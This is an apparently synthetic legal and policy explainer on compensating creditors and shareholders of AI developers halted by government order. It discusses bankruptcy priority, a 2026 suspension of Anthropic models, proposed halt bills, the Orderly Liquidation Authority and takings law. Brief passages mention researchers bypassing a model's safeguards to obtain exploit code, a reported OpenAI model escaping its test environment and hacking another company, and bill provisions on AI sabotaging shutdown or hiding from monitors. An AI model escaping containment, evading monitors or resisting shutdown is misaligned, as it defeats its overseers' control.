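# Compensating creditors and investors when a government halts an AI developer

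## What a government halt does to the people who financed an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A halt order is a binding government order requiring one of these companies to stop training, running or releasing a model, temporarily or permanently. The US government issued something very close to a halt order in June 2026, and Congress is now considering several bills that would explicitly authorize them.

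A halt is meant to protect the public, but it imposes large losses on investors and lenders, who financed the developer on the assumption that it could keep building and selling models. A government that plans to issue halt orders has to decide whether to compensate them. US law already protects creditors when the government takes over a failing large financial company under the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA), Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Each creditor is entitled to at least what an ordinary liquidation would have paid, but there is no equivalent rule for AI developers.

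### The order of payment

The people who finance a company have claims of different strengths on its assets. A secured lender has a claim on particular assets, the collateral. If the company stops paying, the lender can take the collateral, or the proceeds of selling it, up to the amount of the debt. Unsecured creditors have a claim only on what is left. They include bondholders without collateral, suppliers with unpaid bills and people who have won damages against the company. Shareholders own whatever remains after everyone else has been paid in full, which in a failed company is usually nothing.

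In bankruptcy, a lender whose collateral sells for less than the debt becomes an unsecured creditor for the shortfall. The costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary unsecured claims, as are some claims that Congress gave priority, including recent unpaid wages (up to $17,150 per employee) and consumers' deposits (up to $3,800 per person). Preferred shareholders, including most venture investors, generally collect before common shareholders, including most employees.

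How much creditors and investors recover depends heavily on whether the company is still running. Going-concern value is what a buyer would pay for a business that continues to trade, with its staff, customers and prospects in place. Liquidation value is what claimants would receive if someone sold the assets and shared out the proceeds by legal priority. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, the business ends and a trustee carries out this sale and distribution.

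Suppose a hypothetical developer owes $10 billion to a lender with a claim on its chips, and another $10 billion to unsecured creditors. As a going concern it is worth $50 billion, so both groups are safe and the shareholders' stake is worth $30 billion. If a halt stops the business, the chips might sell for $8 billion and everything else for $6 billion. The lender takes the $8 billion and claims the missing $2 billion alongside the unsecured creditors, which leaves $6 billion to cover $12 billion of claims, or 50 cents on the dollar. The lender ends up with $9 billion, the unsecured creditors with $5 billion and the shareholders with nothing, although nobody's legal rights have changed.

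The gap would probably be much wider for a real frontier developer. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May 2026 funding round, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). That price reflects expected future profits, and the company's saleable assets would be worth far less. The most valuable asset is the trained model, which may have no lawful buyer if the government has forbidden anyone to run it.

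### Who has a claim on a frontier developer

The claimants fall into six groups:

- Shareholders are venture funds, large technology companies and employees who took part of their pay in stock. They stand last in line and hold most of the value at risk.
- Lenders may lend to the developer itself, or to separate companies that build data centers for it. A lender of the second sort has no direct claim on the developer but depends on its rent.
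- Cloud providers hold compute commitments, long-term contracts under which the developer must often pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. If it stops paying, the provider is normally an unsecured creditor.
- Chip lessors own the hardware and can take it back. Their main worry is what the chips will then rent for.
- Customers who paid in advance have bought a service that the developer may no longer lawfully supply. Most of them would be unsecured creditors for a refund.
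- Staff have claims for wages and sometimes severance, on top of any stock.

One company can appear several times on this list. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and both rent it computing capacity and sell access to its models through their own clouds. A rule that compensated creditors but not shareholders would cover only part of Amazon's exposure, which would give Amazon a reason to shift money toward that part before any halt.

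### Four kinds of halt

The least costly kind of halt is a blocked release. The company keeps selling its older models, but it earns nothing from a finished product it has paid for, and it loses its head start over rivals. OpenAI went through a mild version in the summer of 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 at the government's request as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A short delay like this costs shareholders some revenue and should cost creditors nothing. A block that lasted while rivals released two or three more generations of models would be much more serious.

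A temporary suspension cuts off income from a product that is already earning money, while interest, wages and compute commitments continue. Whether creditors suffer depends on whether the company's cash outlasts the suspension. A rich developer can absorb a month's suspension at its shareholders' expense, but a heavily indebted one could go bankrupt.

If a government permanently stops a company from training AI models, the company may still sell its existing models but can no longer replace them. The chips, data centers and power supply it lined up for training become stranded compute, meaning they lose value because the government has forbidden their intended use. The effect on creditors also depends on who else has to stop. If the order applies to only one developer, rivals will soon overtake its models but will readily buy its chips. If it applies to the whole industry, the old models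 will hold their value for longer, but the chips will be much harder to sell. Shareholders would probably prefer the industry-wide order, while a lender whose collateral is chips would prefer an order that applies only to its borrower.

In a government takeover, officials or a receiver (the official body that takes control of a company, sells its assets and pays the claims against it) replace the management. This need not destroy much value, since the models may keep running. The owners' loss depends almost entirely on what the government pays them for the business. A takeover is also the kind of halt that most resembles a taking, meaning government action that counts as taking private property and so requires just compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

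### The June 2026 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

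The directive's terms did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off everyone, though its older models stayed available.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the halt. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, using prompts that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It complied, but argued in its June 12 statement that applying the same standard across the industry would stop essentially all new releases.

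The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, and public access returned on July 1. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls were lifted 18 days after Anthropic pulled Fable 5.

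*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to new models, staff to work alongside them and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

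Anthropic's two statements and Bove's report give no figure for what the halt cost, and none of them mentions a claim for compensation by Anthropic or anyone else. It is still possible to see roughly where the losses fell.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight and received an apology. When the model came back, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for up to half of the weekly usage limit, but only through July 7, and did not describe this as compensation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost whatever they would have earned by selling access to it through their clouds. Anthropic's shareholders bore the company's lost revenue, and also bear the expense of the staff and computing capacity it promised to the government. Its creditors probably lost nothing, since the older models kept bringing in revenue and the company could easily raise money.

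The precedent may have been the larger cost to shareholders. Anthropic had recently filed paperwork for an initial public offering, and Bove suggested that the risk of the government turning off its models at will could hinder the offering. The same article still put the company's value at roughly $1 trillion, so no fall was visible at the time. But a private company's valuation changes only when someone does a deal, so this is weak evidence either way.

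Anthropic also had good reasons not to ask for money. A damages claim would have made it harder to get its models back, keep the federal contracts it relied on and complete the public share sale it was preparing. A lender to a company that never reopens has no such relationship with the government to protect, so the June case, which ended without a damages claim, is a poor guide to what would follow a permanent halt.

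The case also shows that a compensation rule would have to settle whether the payer covers losses that the company could have prevented by preparing. The directive covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic also lost American business because it could not tell which users were American. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told developers to evaluate whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could have kept its American customers.

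### Halt powers before Congress

Anthropic's complaint in June was about procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statute with a fair and transparent process. Several proposals would now provide such a process.

The most detailed proposal on shutdowns is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, days after news that an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and hacked another AI company (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year.

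The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four types:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
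- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary could then order proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the asset would survive but earn nothing. The company would have 48 hours to request reconsideration and 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The request would not pause the order, and it would count as denied if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The bill sets no maximum length for an order.

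It has no clause compensating the company, its lenders, its cloud providers or its customers, and it does not suspend the company's debts while an order is in force.

The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Defying an order for a year would therefore cost up to $7.3 billion, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's May valuation. For owners who expect a permanent shutdown to wipe them out, that is a small price for delay, although the Attorney General could also sue to enforce the order. Compensation would make owners less tempted to resist.

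The June suspension would probably not have qualified under this bill. Amazon's researchers had found a way around a safeguard, but nobody had died, and the model had not hidden anything or escaped control. The government used export controls, which it would still have if the bill passed. A compensation rule that covered only orders under a new AI statute would therefore exclude the only real case so far.

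The other leading bills give the main role to the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Halt power |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Commerce can block a release, issue emergency halt orders and limit how fast capabilities grow |
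| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Commerce can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

Halts under the MONITOR Act would mostly be blocked releases. The SAFE AI Act goes further because it could limit growth in the inputs to development as well as in capabilities, which comes close to a partial halt to training. Its emergency halt orders would be available almost immediately, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes these orders as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a liable developer failed, the victims would normally rank as unsecured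 creditors, which would reduce the share left for the others.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's use even inside the company that built it, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post. Such an order would hurt investors more than a ban on sales, because developers use their own models to write code and do research.

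According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would confine government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Limiting the grounds for a halt helps investors by making one less likely, but it does nothing for them after a halt has happened.

Neither Hashim and colleagues nor Jacobs's announcement mentions a compensation clause in any of the three Commerce bills, though short summaries could easily omit one. Without such a clause in a halt statute, claimants would have to rely on ordinary bankruptcy law, which divides a loss without reducing it, and on whatever the Fifth Amendment guarantees them.

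## How the Orderly Liquidation Authority protects creditors

In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government rescued several large financial companies with public money and let Lehman Brothers go through a disorderly bankruptcy. Congress created the Orderly Liquidation Authority (OLA) in 2010 to give officials another option. It lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks, wind up other failing financial companies in a similar way. The government could not use the OLA on an AI developer, but its protections for creditors are the natural starting point for drafting a rule on halts.

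A takeover starts with a recommendation, usually from the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC. The Treasury Secretary must then find, among other things, that the company is in default or close to it, and that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage US financial stability. If the company's directors object, a federal court in Washington reviews the decision. The FDIC (2011) explained in an interim rule that the court considers only whether the company is a financial company and whether it is failing. If the court does not act within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead automatically.

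As receiver, the FDIC controls the company. It can run the business, sell it in pieces or move the valuable parts into a bridge company, a temporary company that the FDIC controls. Shareholders and unsecured creditors lose their rights against the company's assets, except the right to payment, so the size of that payment is their main remaining protection.

### One figure as floor and ceiling

The promise to creditors is in section 5390 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, and it depends on two provisions.

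Under subsection (d)(2), the FDIC's "maximum liability" to anyone with a claim equals what that person would have received if the FDIC had never become receiver and the company had been liquidated under Chapter 7 or a similar state law. Subsection (a)(7)(B) makes that same amount the minimum, providing that a creditor "shall, in no event, receive less" than its entitlement under (d)(2).

Together these provisions form a no-worse-off guarantee, a promise that each claimant will receive at least what it would have received in a stated comparison case, called the comparison baseline. Here the baseline is the hypothetical Chapter 7 liquidation.

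Congress set a low baseline for the guarantee. In Chapter 11, the other main kind of corporate bankruptcy, a company usually keeps operating while it restructures its debts, so creditors can share in its going-concern value. A creditor that would have recovered more in Chapter 11 cannot claim the difference under the guarantee. Subsection (d)(2) also sets no date for the comparison, which leaves room for argument when prices are moving quickly. A separate provision for customers of failed brokers uses the day the FDIC takes over.

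Creditors can receive more than the Chapter 7 amount despite the ceiling, which seems to limit only what they can demand. If the receiver raises more than a Chapter 7 trustee would have, it still distributes the extra money in the statutory order of payment, and the FDIC described the Chapter 7 amount as a minimum. A bondholder with a Chapter 7 amount of $24 million might receive $30 million because the receiver did well, but could probably sue for only $24 million.

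The floor in (a)(7)(B) applies only to a "creditor", so it does not protect shareholders. This rarely matters when a financial company fails, because its shareholders would have received nothing in Chapter 7 anyway. It would matter much more for an AI developer that was solvent when the government halted it.

### Who gets paid first

Under subsection (b)(5), secured lenders keep their claims on their collateral, and any shortfall counts as an unsecured claim, as in bankruptcy. Subsection (b)(1) then ranks the unsecured claims:

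1. the receiver's own administrative expenses
2. debts to the US government
3. wages from the last 180 days, up to $11,725 per employee, adjusted for inflation
4. recent contributions due to employee benefit plans, under a related cap
5. general and senior debts, including those to most suppliers and bondholders
6. subordinated debts, which rank behind general creditors
7. pay due to senior executives and directors
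8. shareholders' claims

The OLA ranks anything owed to the United States near the top, ahead of wages, which would cause trouble in a halt statute. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Statutory Addendum* (2014), a set of statutes from a lawsuit against the OLA, includes the Chapter 7 rule, which ranks fines and penalties behind ordinary unsecured debts unless they compensate for an actual financial loss.

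A developer that defied a halt order under the AI Kill Switch Act could owe billions of dollars in penalties. If Congress copied the OLA's ranking, the government could collect all of that before staff, suppliers or bondholders received anything. The floor would protect these creditors, because it guarantees them at least what they would have recovered in a hypothetical Chapter 7 case, where the penalties would rank behind them. But someone would then have to fund top-up payments to creditors who recovered less than the guaranteed amount, replacing what the government had taken. Ranking the penalties behind the creditors in the first place would be simpler.

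### Unequal treatment of similar creditors

The receiver must normally treat creditors of the same rank alike. Subsection (b)(4) allows an exception if the FDIC determines that it is necessary for one of four purposes:

- to maximize the value of the company's assets
- to start or continue operations essential to the receivership or a bridge company
- to maximize the present value of the proceeds from selling the assets
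- to minimize losses on their sale

Every other creditor of that rank must still receive at least the Chapter 7 amount.

The exception exists because a supplier that expects 30 cents on the dollar for its old bills may refuse to keep supplying, and the business may stop operating. Paying that supplier in full can leave the other creditors better off, even though they receive a smaller share of the proceeds. The FDIC pointed to its experience with failed banks, where buyers had often paid a premium to take over all the deposits because they valued the customer relationships.

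Subsection (d)(4) also lets the FDIC make extra payments to creditors, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, where it considers them necessary or appropriate to minimize the receiver's losses. No claimant may receive more than the face value of its proven claim. Paying one creditor extra does not oblige the FDIC to pay anyone else extra.

The FDIC considerably narrowed these broad powers in a 2011 rule. It said that extra payments would be "very rare" and would never go to shareholders, holders of subordinated debt, or holders of unsecured senior debt with a term of more than 360 days. It had never paid these groups extra in bank receiverships, because doing so would not have raised recoveries. It thought short-term lenders were highly unlikely to qualify, and required a vote of its board before any of them could receive extra payments. More likely candidates were payment processors, utilities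 with a local monopoly, and vendors of software that the company could not replace.

The FDIC must also tell Congress, within 60 days of taking over a company, which claimants it has treated differently, how much it paid them and why. It must publish the same information online and update it at least quarterly. If the company's assets do not cover what the FDIC borrowed from the Treasury, the FDIC can take back some of the extra payments.

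If the government halted an AI developer, the obvious creditor to pay in full would be the cloud provider that stores the model's weights, since someone has to keep them secure during the halt. The payment would probably qualify as an essential operation, but the case for making other creditors bear the cost is weaker than in finance. Paying a financial company's payment processor keeps a valuable business running, whereas paying to guard a model that nobody may run protects the public and earns the creditors nothing unless the government later lifts the order. It would therefore be fairer for the government to cover the payment.

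### A worked example

Suppose a failed company has no secured debt and owes $20 million to suppliers and $80 million to bondholders, and the two groups rank equally. A Chapter 7 liquidation would yield $30 million after costs, or 30 cents for each dollar of debt. Under the Orderly Liquidation Authority, the suppliers must therefore get at least $6 million and the bondholders at least $24 million.

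The FDIC takes over instead and pays the suppliers their full $20 million so that they keep supplying. The bondholders receive whatever is left. The table shows the results, in millions of dollars, for different amounts the FDIC might recover from the company.

| Receiver realizes | Suppliers receive | Bondholders receive | Top-up due to bondholders | Bondholders' share under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
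| 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| 44 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 35.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

The bondholders reach their guaranteed floor if the receiver realizes $44 million. At $50 million, they receive $6 million more than the floor. At $40 million, they fall $4 million short, and the FDIC owes them a top-up payment. Because the suppliers received $14 million more than they would have in Chapter 7, the receiver has to realize at least $14 million more than a Chapter 7 liquidation would to bring the bondholders up to the floor.

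The $4 million cannot come from the company, because its $40 million has already been paid out. The FDIC would have to recover the $4 million from the suppliers or charge other financial firms.

This makes the guarantee expensive unless a receiver can add value by keeping the business running. A halt order may forbid the operations that would bring in the extra $14 million. A receiver for a halted AI developer should therefore be much more reluctant to pay any supplier in full, unless it can sell a part of the business that is still lawful.

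The last column shows that with $50 million to share equally, the bondholders would have received $40 million, which is $10 million more than they got. Whether paying the suppliers in full hurt the bondholders depends on what the suppliers would have done otherwise. If they would have stopped supplying the company and left it worth only $30 million, the payment made the bondholders $6 million better off. If they would have kept supplying it anyway, the receiver gave them $10 million at the bondholders' expense. The floor is $24 million in both cases, so the guarantee is met whether or not the payment was needed. Only the requirement that unequal treatment be necessary for one of the four purposes guards against unneeded payments.

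### What a creditor can sue for

A creditor that disagrees with the FDIC's decision on its claim can sue in federal district court, which owes that decision no deference. But under subsection (e), courts generally may not restrain the FDIC as receiver or interfere with its powers, and the only remedy against it is money. The bondholders in the example could not get an order stopping the payment to the suppliers or blocking a sale because they thought the price too low.

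The ceiling tightens this restriction. Suppose the receiver realized $50 million and had no good reason to favor the suppliers. The bondholders have received $30 million, which exceeds the FDIC's maximum liability to them of $24 million. On a plain reading, they have no damages to collect even if the FDIC broke the equal-treatment rule. The FDIC expected that publishing the names of favored creditors would help others challenge the payments, but it is hard to see what a creditor who has already received more than the floor would win.

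A halt statute would probably need some version of the money-only rule so that the government can act first and pay later. If a lender could get an injunction against the receiver, it might delay the shutdown of a dangerous model while the court considered a debt dispute. The drafters should then be more careful about the ceiling, since a creditor that can neither stop the receiver nor collect damages has no way to enforce equal treatment.

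### State National Bank v. Lew

Eleven states challenged the OLA in a lawsuit alongside State National Bank of Big Spring, a small Texas bank with its own complaints about the Dodd-Frank Act. The states and their pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies. The states argued that the OLA was unconstitutional because it denied them due process, gave officials too much discretion and violated the requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws.

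The states' central objection was about equal treatment of creditors. In Chapter 7 bankruptcy, creditors of the same rank share in proportion to their claims. In Chapter 11, a reorganization plan must treat every claim in a class alike, unless a creditor agrees to accept less. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Appellants file briefs with D.C. Circuit in State National Bank of Big Spring* (2014) summarized the states' argument that the FDIC's discretion to favor some creditors took away all creditors' right to equal repayment. The states said that losing this right had already harmed them, even without a takeover, because a rational investor would prefer a bond that still carried it.

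The government replied that the states could be harmed only if a company they had invested in got into financial trouble and officials chose the OLA over bankruptcy. Even then, the states would have to lose more than they would have in bankruptcy, despite the Chapter 7 floor.

District Judge Huvelle (2013) dismissed the states' claims in *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al*. She held that investors have no property right in the Bankruptcy Code staying as it is, and that the harm the states feared was speculative. She accepted that some creditors might do worse under the OLA than in Chapter 11, but thought others might do better, since the OLA was meant to reduce losses.

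The states lost again on appeal. In the D.C. Circuit's *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015), Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was too early to consider how the government might use the power. The states had not shown that their bonds were worth less, and their theory would have let virtually any investor challenge any bankruptcy-related law in advance. The court did not decide whether unequal treatment is constitutional, but said the states could raise their constitutional arguments if a liquidation injured them.

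The government's reply answered only part of the states' complaint. The floor ensures that a creditor does no worse than in Chapter 7, but the states also objected to unequal shares, which the floor does not prevent. In the example, the bondholders still received $10 million less than they would have under an equal split. The better defense of the OLA is that equal treatment does creditors little good if it leaves much less to share, but that defense works only when favoring a creditor raises the total.

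Investors in an AI developer would probably face the same obstacle as the states if they challenged a compensation rule before any halt had cost them money. The developer might avoid that obstacle if a court followed the reasoning in the same decision. There, the D.C. Circuit let the Texas bank challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau already regulated the bank.

### Why officials have never used it

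The government had still never used the OLA when *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) examined why officials passed it over in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, failed that month. Depositors began to run on a Wednesday, and regulators closed the bank that Friday. By Sunday evening the government had promised to protect all deposits there and at Signature Bank, including those above the insurance limit. The Federal Reserve also opened an emergency lending program for the whole banking system. Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the deposit insurance fund around $20 billion.

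Zhang's main explanation is that the OLA deals with one company at a time, while officials faced a panic that had begun to spread. Rescuing or closing one company does little to reassure depositors at other banks who wonder whether theirs is next.

Zhang also argues that officials were afraid to try an untested tool and preferred methods that had worked before. They had little time and poor information, and a mistake could have damaged the whole economy. Wealthy and politically connected people were also publicly demanding a rescue.

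Silicon Valley Bank is an imperfect test of the OLA, however. The OLA excludes insured banks, as Zhang notes, so the FDIC could at most have used it on the bank's parent company. The FDIC put the bank itself into an ordinary bank receivership, and the exceptional step was protecting the uninsured depositors. The episode is good evidence that officials avoid imposing losses during a panic, but weaker evidence about the OLA.

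The failure of Credit Suisse the same month supports Zhang's argument better. The Swiss regulator had approved the bank's emergency plans a year earlier and described them as ready to implement. Zhang thinks the trouble was confined to that one bank. The Swiss authorities still abandoned the plans and arranged for UBS, a rival, to take over Credit Suisse with government support. They wiped out about $17 billion of Credit Suisse's bonds while rescuing its shareholders, which reversed the usual order of payment. A statutory floor should prevent this, but only if officials use the procedure it belongs to.

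Zhang proposes that Congress extend the system to smaller institutions, so that regulators can practice when less is at stake. Such practice would be difficult in AI because there are so few frontier developers, and the first receivership might well involve a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Zhang's point about panics suggests that an OLA-style process would suit an order against one developer better than an industry-wide halt, which would hit the developers, their cloud providers and their lenders at once.

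The OLA has never been used, so nobody has had to calculate a Chapter 7 amount under it or pay a creditor the difference. A halt statute could copy the wording of the guarantee, but no precedents would show how much the guarantee is worth.

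## Whether the Constitution already requires compensation

If Congress passed a halt statute with no compensation clause, investors and lenders would have to sue under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Their chances would depend mostly on whether the government took over the company or only ordered it to stop. Owners would probably be entitled to payment after a takeover but would usually lose after a stop order, although a permanent order that left them with nothing of value would be harder to decide.

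A court would have to answer five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the claimant own something that counts as property?
2. Did the government take possession of it, or only forbid a use of it?
3. If it only forbade a use, did the property lose all of its value or only some?
4. Did the danger excuse the government from paying?
5. Did the law authorize the order?

### What a developer owns

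Property rights come from existing law, such as state law, not from the Constitution. The Supreme Court stated this rule in a 1984 case, and a judge in *United Nuclear Corporation v. The United States* later quoted it. Under that rule, a developer plainly owns its chips and buildings, but it is less obvious whether its model weights count as its property.

Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright does not cover model weights, because they are produced by a mathematical process and have no human author. Patents rarely apply either. Developers therefore protect weights as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it.

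Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had to give regulators health and safety data before it could sell its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978, federal pesticide law let companies mark parts of their data as trade secrets, which the government promised not to disclose. The Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking. Congress changed the terms in 1978, and companies that submitted data after that had no claim because they knew what the government might do with it.

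A trade secret stops being property once the public knows it. An order to publish the weights would therefore destroy the asset, while a halt order would leave the developer owning a secret it may not use. A company that has already released its weights publicly has no secret left, so it would have to base its claim on something else.

A developer would have more trouble claiming that the government took its business. In College Savings Bank, a 1999 case, the Supreme Court said that a company's assets, including its goodwill, are property, but that the activity of doing business and making a profit is not.

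Permission to operate is an even weaker basis for a compensation claim. In litigation over an idle nuclear plant, the government argued that a conditional license is not property. AI developers do not yet need a federal license, so running a model is a use of something they own. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would change that for new releases. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) advises regulators to specify what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

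### Seized mines and closed mines

Two cases from the Second World War show how much the right to compensation depends on whether the government takes possession of the property. In May 1943 the government seized most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property!" It kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October.

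In United States v. Pewee Coal Co., decided in 1951, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government's control of a coal mine was a taking, but they disagreed about how much it owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 under government control, and a lower court had awarded the company only $2,241.26, the part it attributed to the government's operation of the mine. Four justices thought that a government that runs a business should bear its losses, as any owner would. Justice Reed, who thought the government should pay only for extra losses that it caused, cast the deciding vote to uphold the award. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing.

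That split would matter if the government took over a developer that was losing money. Under the four justices' approach, taxpayers would cover all operating losses during the takeover, while under Reed's they would cover only the losses the takeover caused.

The gold mines fared worse. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop operating within 60 days, except for basic maintenance. It wanted to save scarce equipment and hoped the miners would move to copper and other essential mines. The order lasted until June 1945. The government never occupied the mines or made the owners sell anything.

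The U.S. Supreme Court held in United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958) that a wartime order closing gold mines was not a taking. It stressed that the government had not taken possession of the mines, that the restrictions were temporary and that war required strict control of resources. It considered the mine owners' losses incidental to a lawful regulation. The government had estimated that it might owe $30 million to $60 million if it lost.

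Justice Harlan dissented. He argued that the government had wanted only to shut the mines completely and release the miners, and had achieved both. Because the owners could not use their property profitably, he considered the practical result the same as a seizure. He thought it absurd for compensation to depend on whether officials had planted a flag at the mines.

Harlan's argument fits an AI halt well, since the government's aim would be to keep the model from running. The majority's reasoning fits less well in one respect, because gold left in the ground for three years is still there afterward, whereas a frontier model left idle that long would be nearly worthless. But the majority's distinction between closing a business and seizing it is still the law, and it favors the government in most kinds of halt.

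In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule on seizure protects movable goods as well as land. To support prices, a federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop in some years. The government argued that the growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for property.

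An order to give the government chips, a copy of the weights, or computing time would closely resemble the order in Horne. But Anthropic promised computing capacity in June 2026 as part of an agreement, which would make a takings claim much harder.

### Losing all of the value or some of it

If the government only forbids a use, courts next consider how much value is left. In Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), the state had barred a landowner from building on two beachfront lots. The Supreme Court held that a rule removing all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good its purpose, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

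This helps AI developers less than it seems to. The same opinion said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is to be sold. Judges have disagreed about whether the total-loss rule covers trade secrets. In Philip Morris v. Reilly, which Musser describes, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority treated disclosure as a total loss. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but thought the law failed the ordinary test.

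Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that the stricter rule will help AI companies. The paper discusses xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI appealed. A developer challenging a halt would not have that weakness in its case, since a halt would clearly affect the weights.

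A temporary order is unlikely to count as a total loss. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Lucas rule to a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended. A developer could reply that its model would be obsolete by then. The distinction is reasonable, but the developer would still have to persuade a court to extend a rule about land to a model.

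The result also depends on what the court counts as the whole property. The Environmental Law Reporter (1994) summarizes a case about a company that could not get a permit to fill 12.5 acres, the remainder of a much larger tract. The court left out 199 acres that the company had developed or sold earlier and another 38.5 acres that it had essentially given up for a state permit. It therefore found that the company had lost all use of its property and that the government had to pay. A permanent ban on Fable 5 would be close to a total loss if a court looked only at that model, but a partial loss if it looked at all of Anthropic's models.

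In December 2024, the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar takings claim from TikTok and upheld a law that banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court reasoned that the owner had options, including a sale, that would preserve some value.

Partial losses fall under a looser test from Penn Central v. New York City, a 1978 case about the city's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts weigh three factors:

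- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment
- the character of the government's action, including how closely it resembles a seizure and what public purpose it serves

Governments usually win under this test. During the Covid-19 pandemic, businesses that sued over closure orders almost always lost. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected a takings claim in 2020, noting that the governor's closure order was temporary and protected lives. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected another, from a Mississippi tanning salon that its city had closed for several weeks. The owners in these cases kept their premises and equipment and could use them again when the orders ended. An AI developer would have a better argument if the halt lasted for years, or if a rival overtook it in the meantime.

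### Emergencies and dangerous uses

The government does not have to pay for property it destroys to deal with an immediate emergency. In December 1941, American troops in Manila destroyed oil companies' facilities as Japanese forces approached. The Supreme Court denied compensation in 1952.

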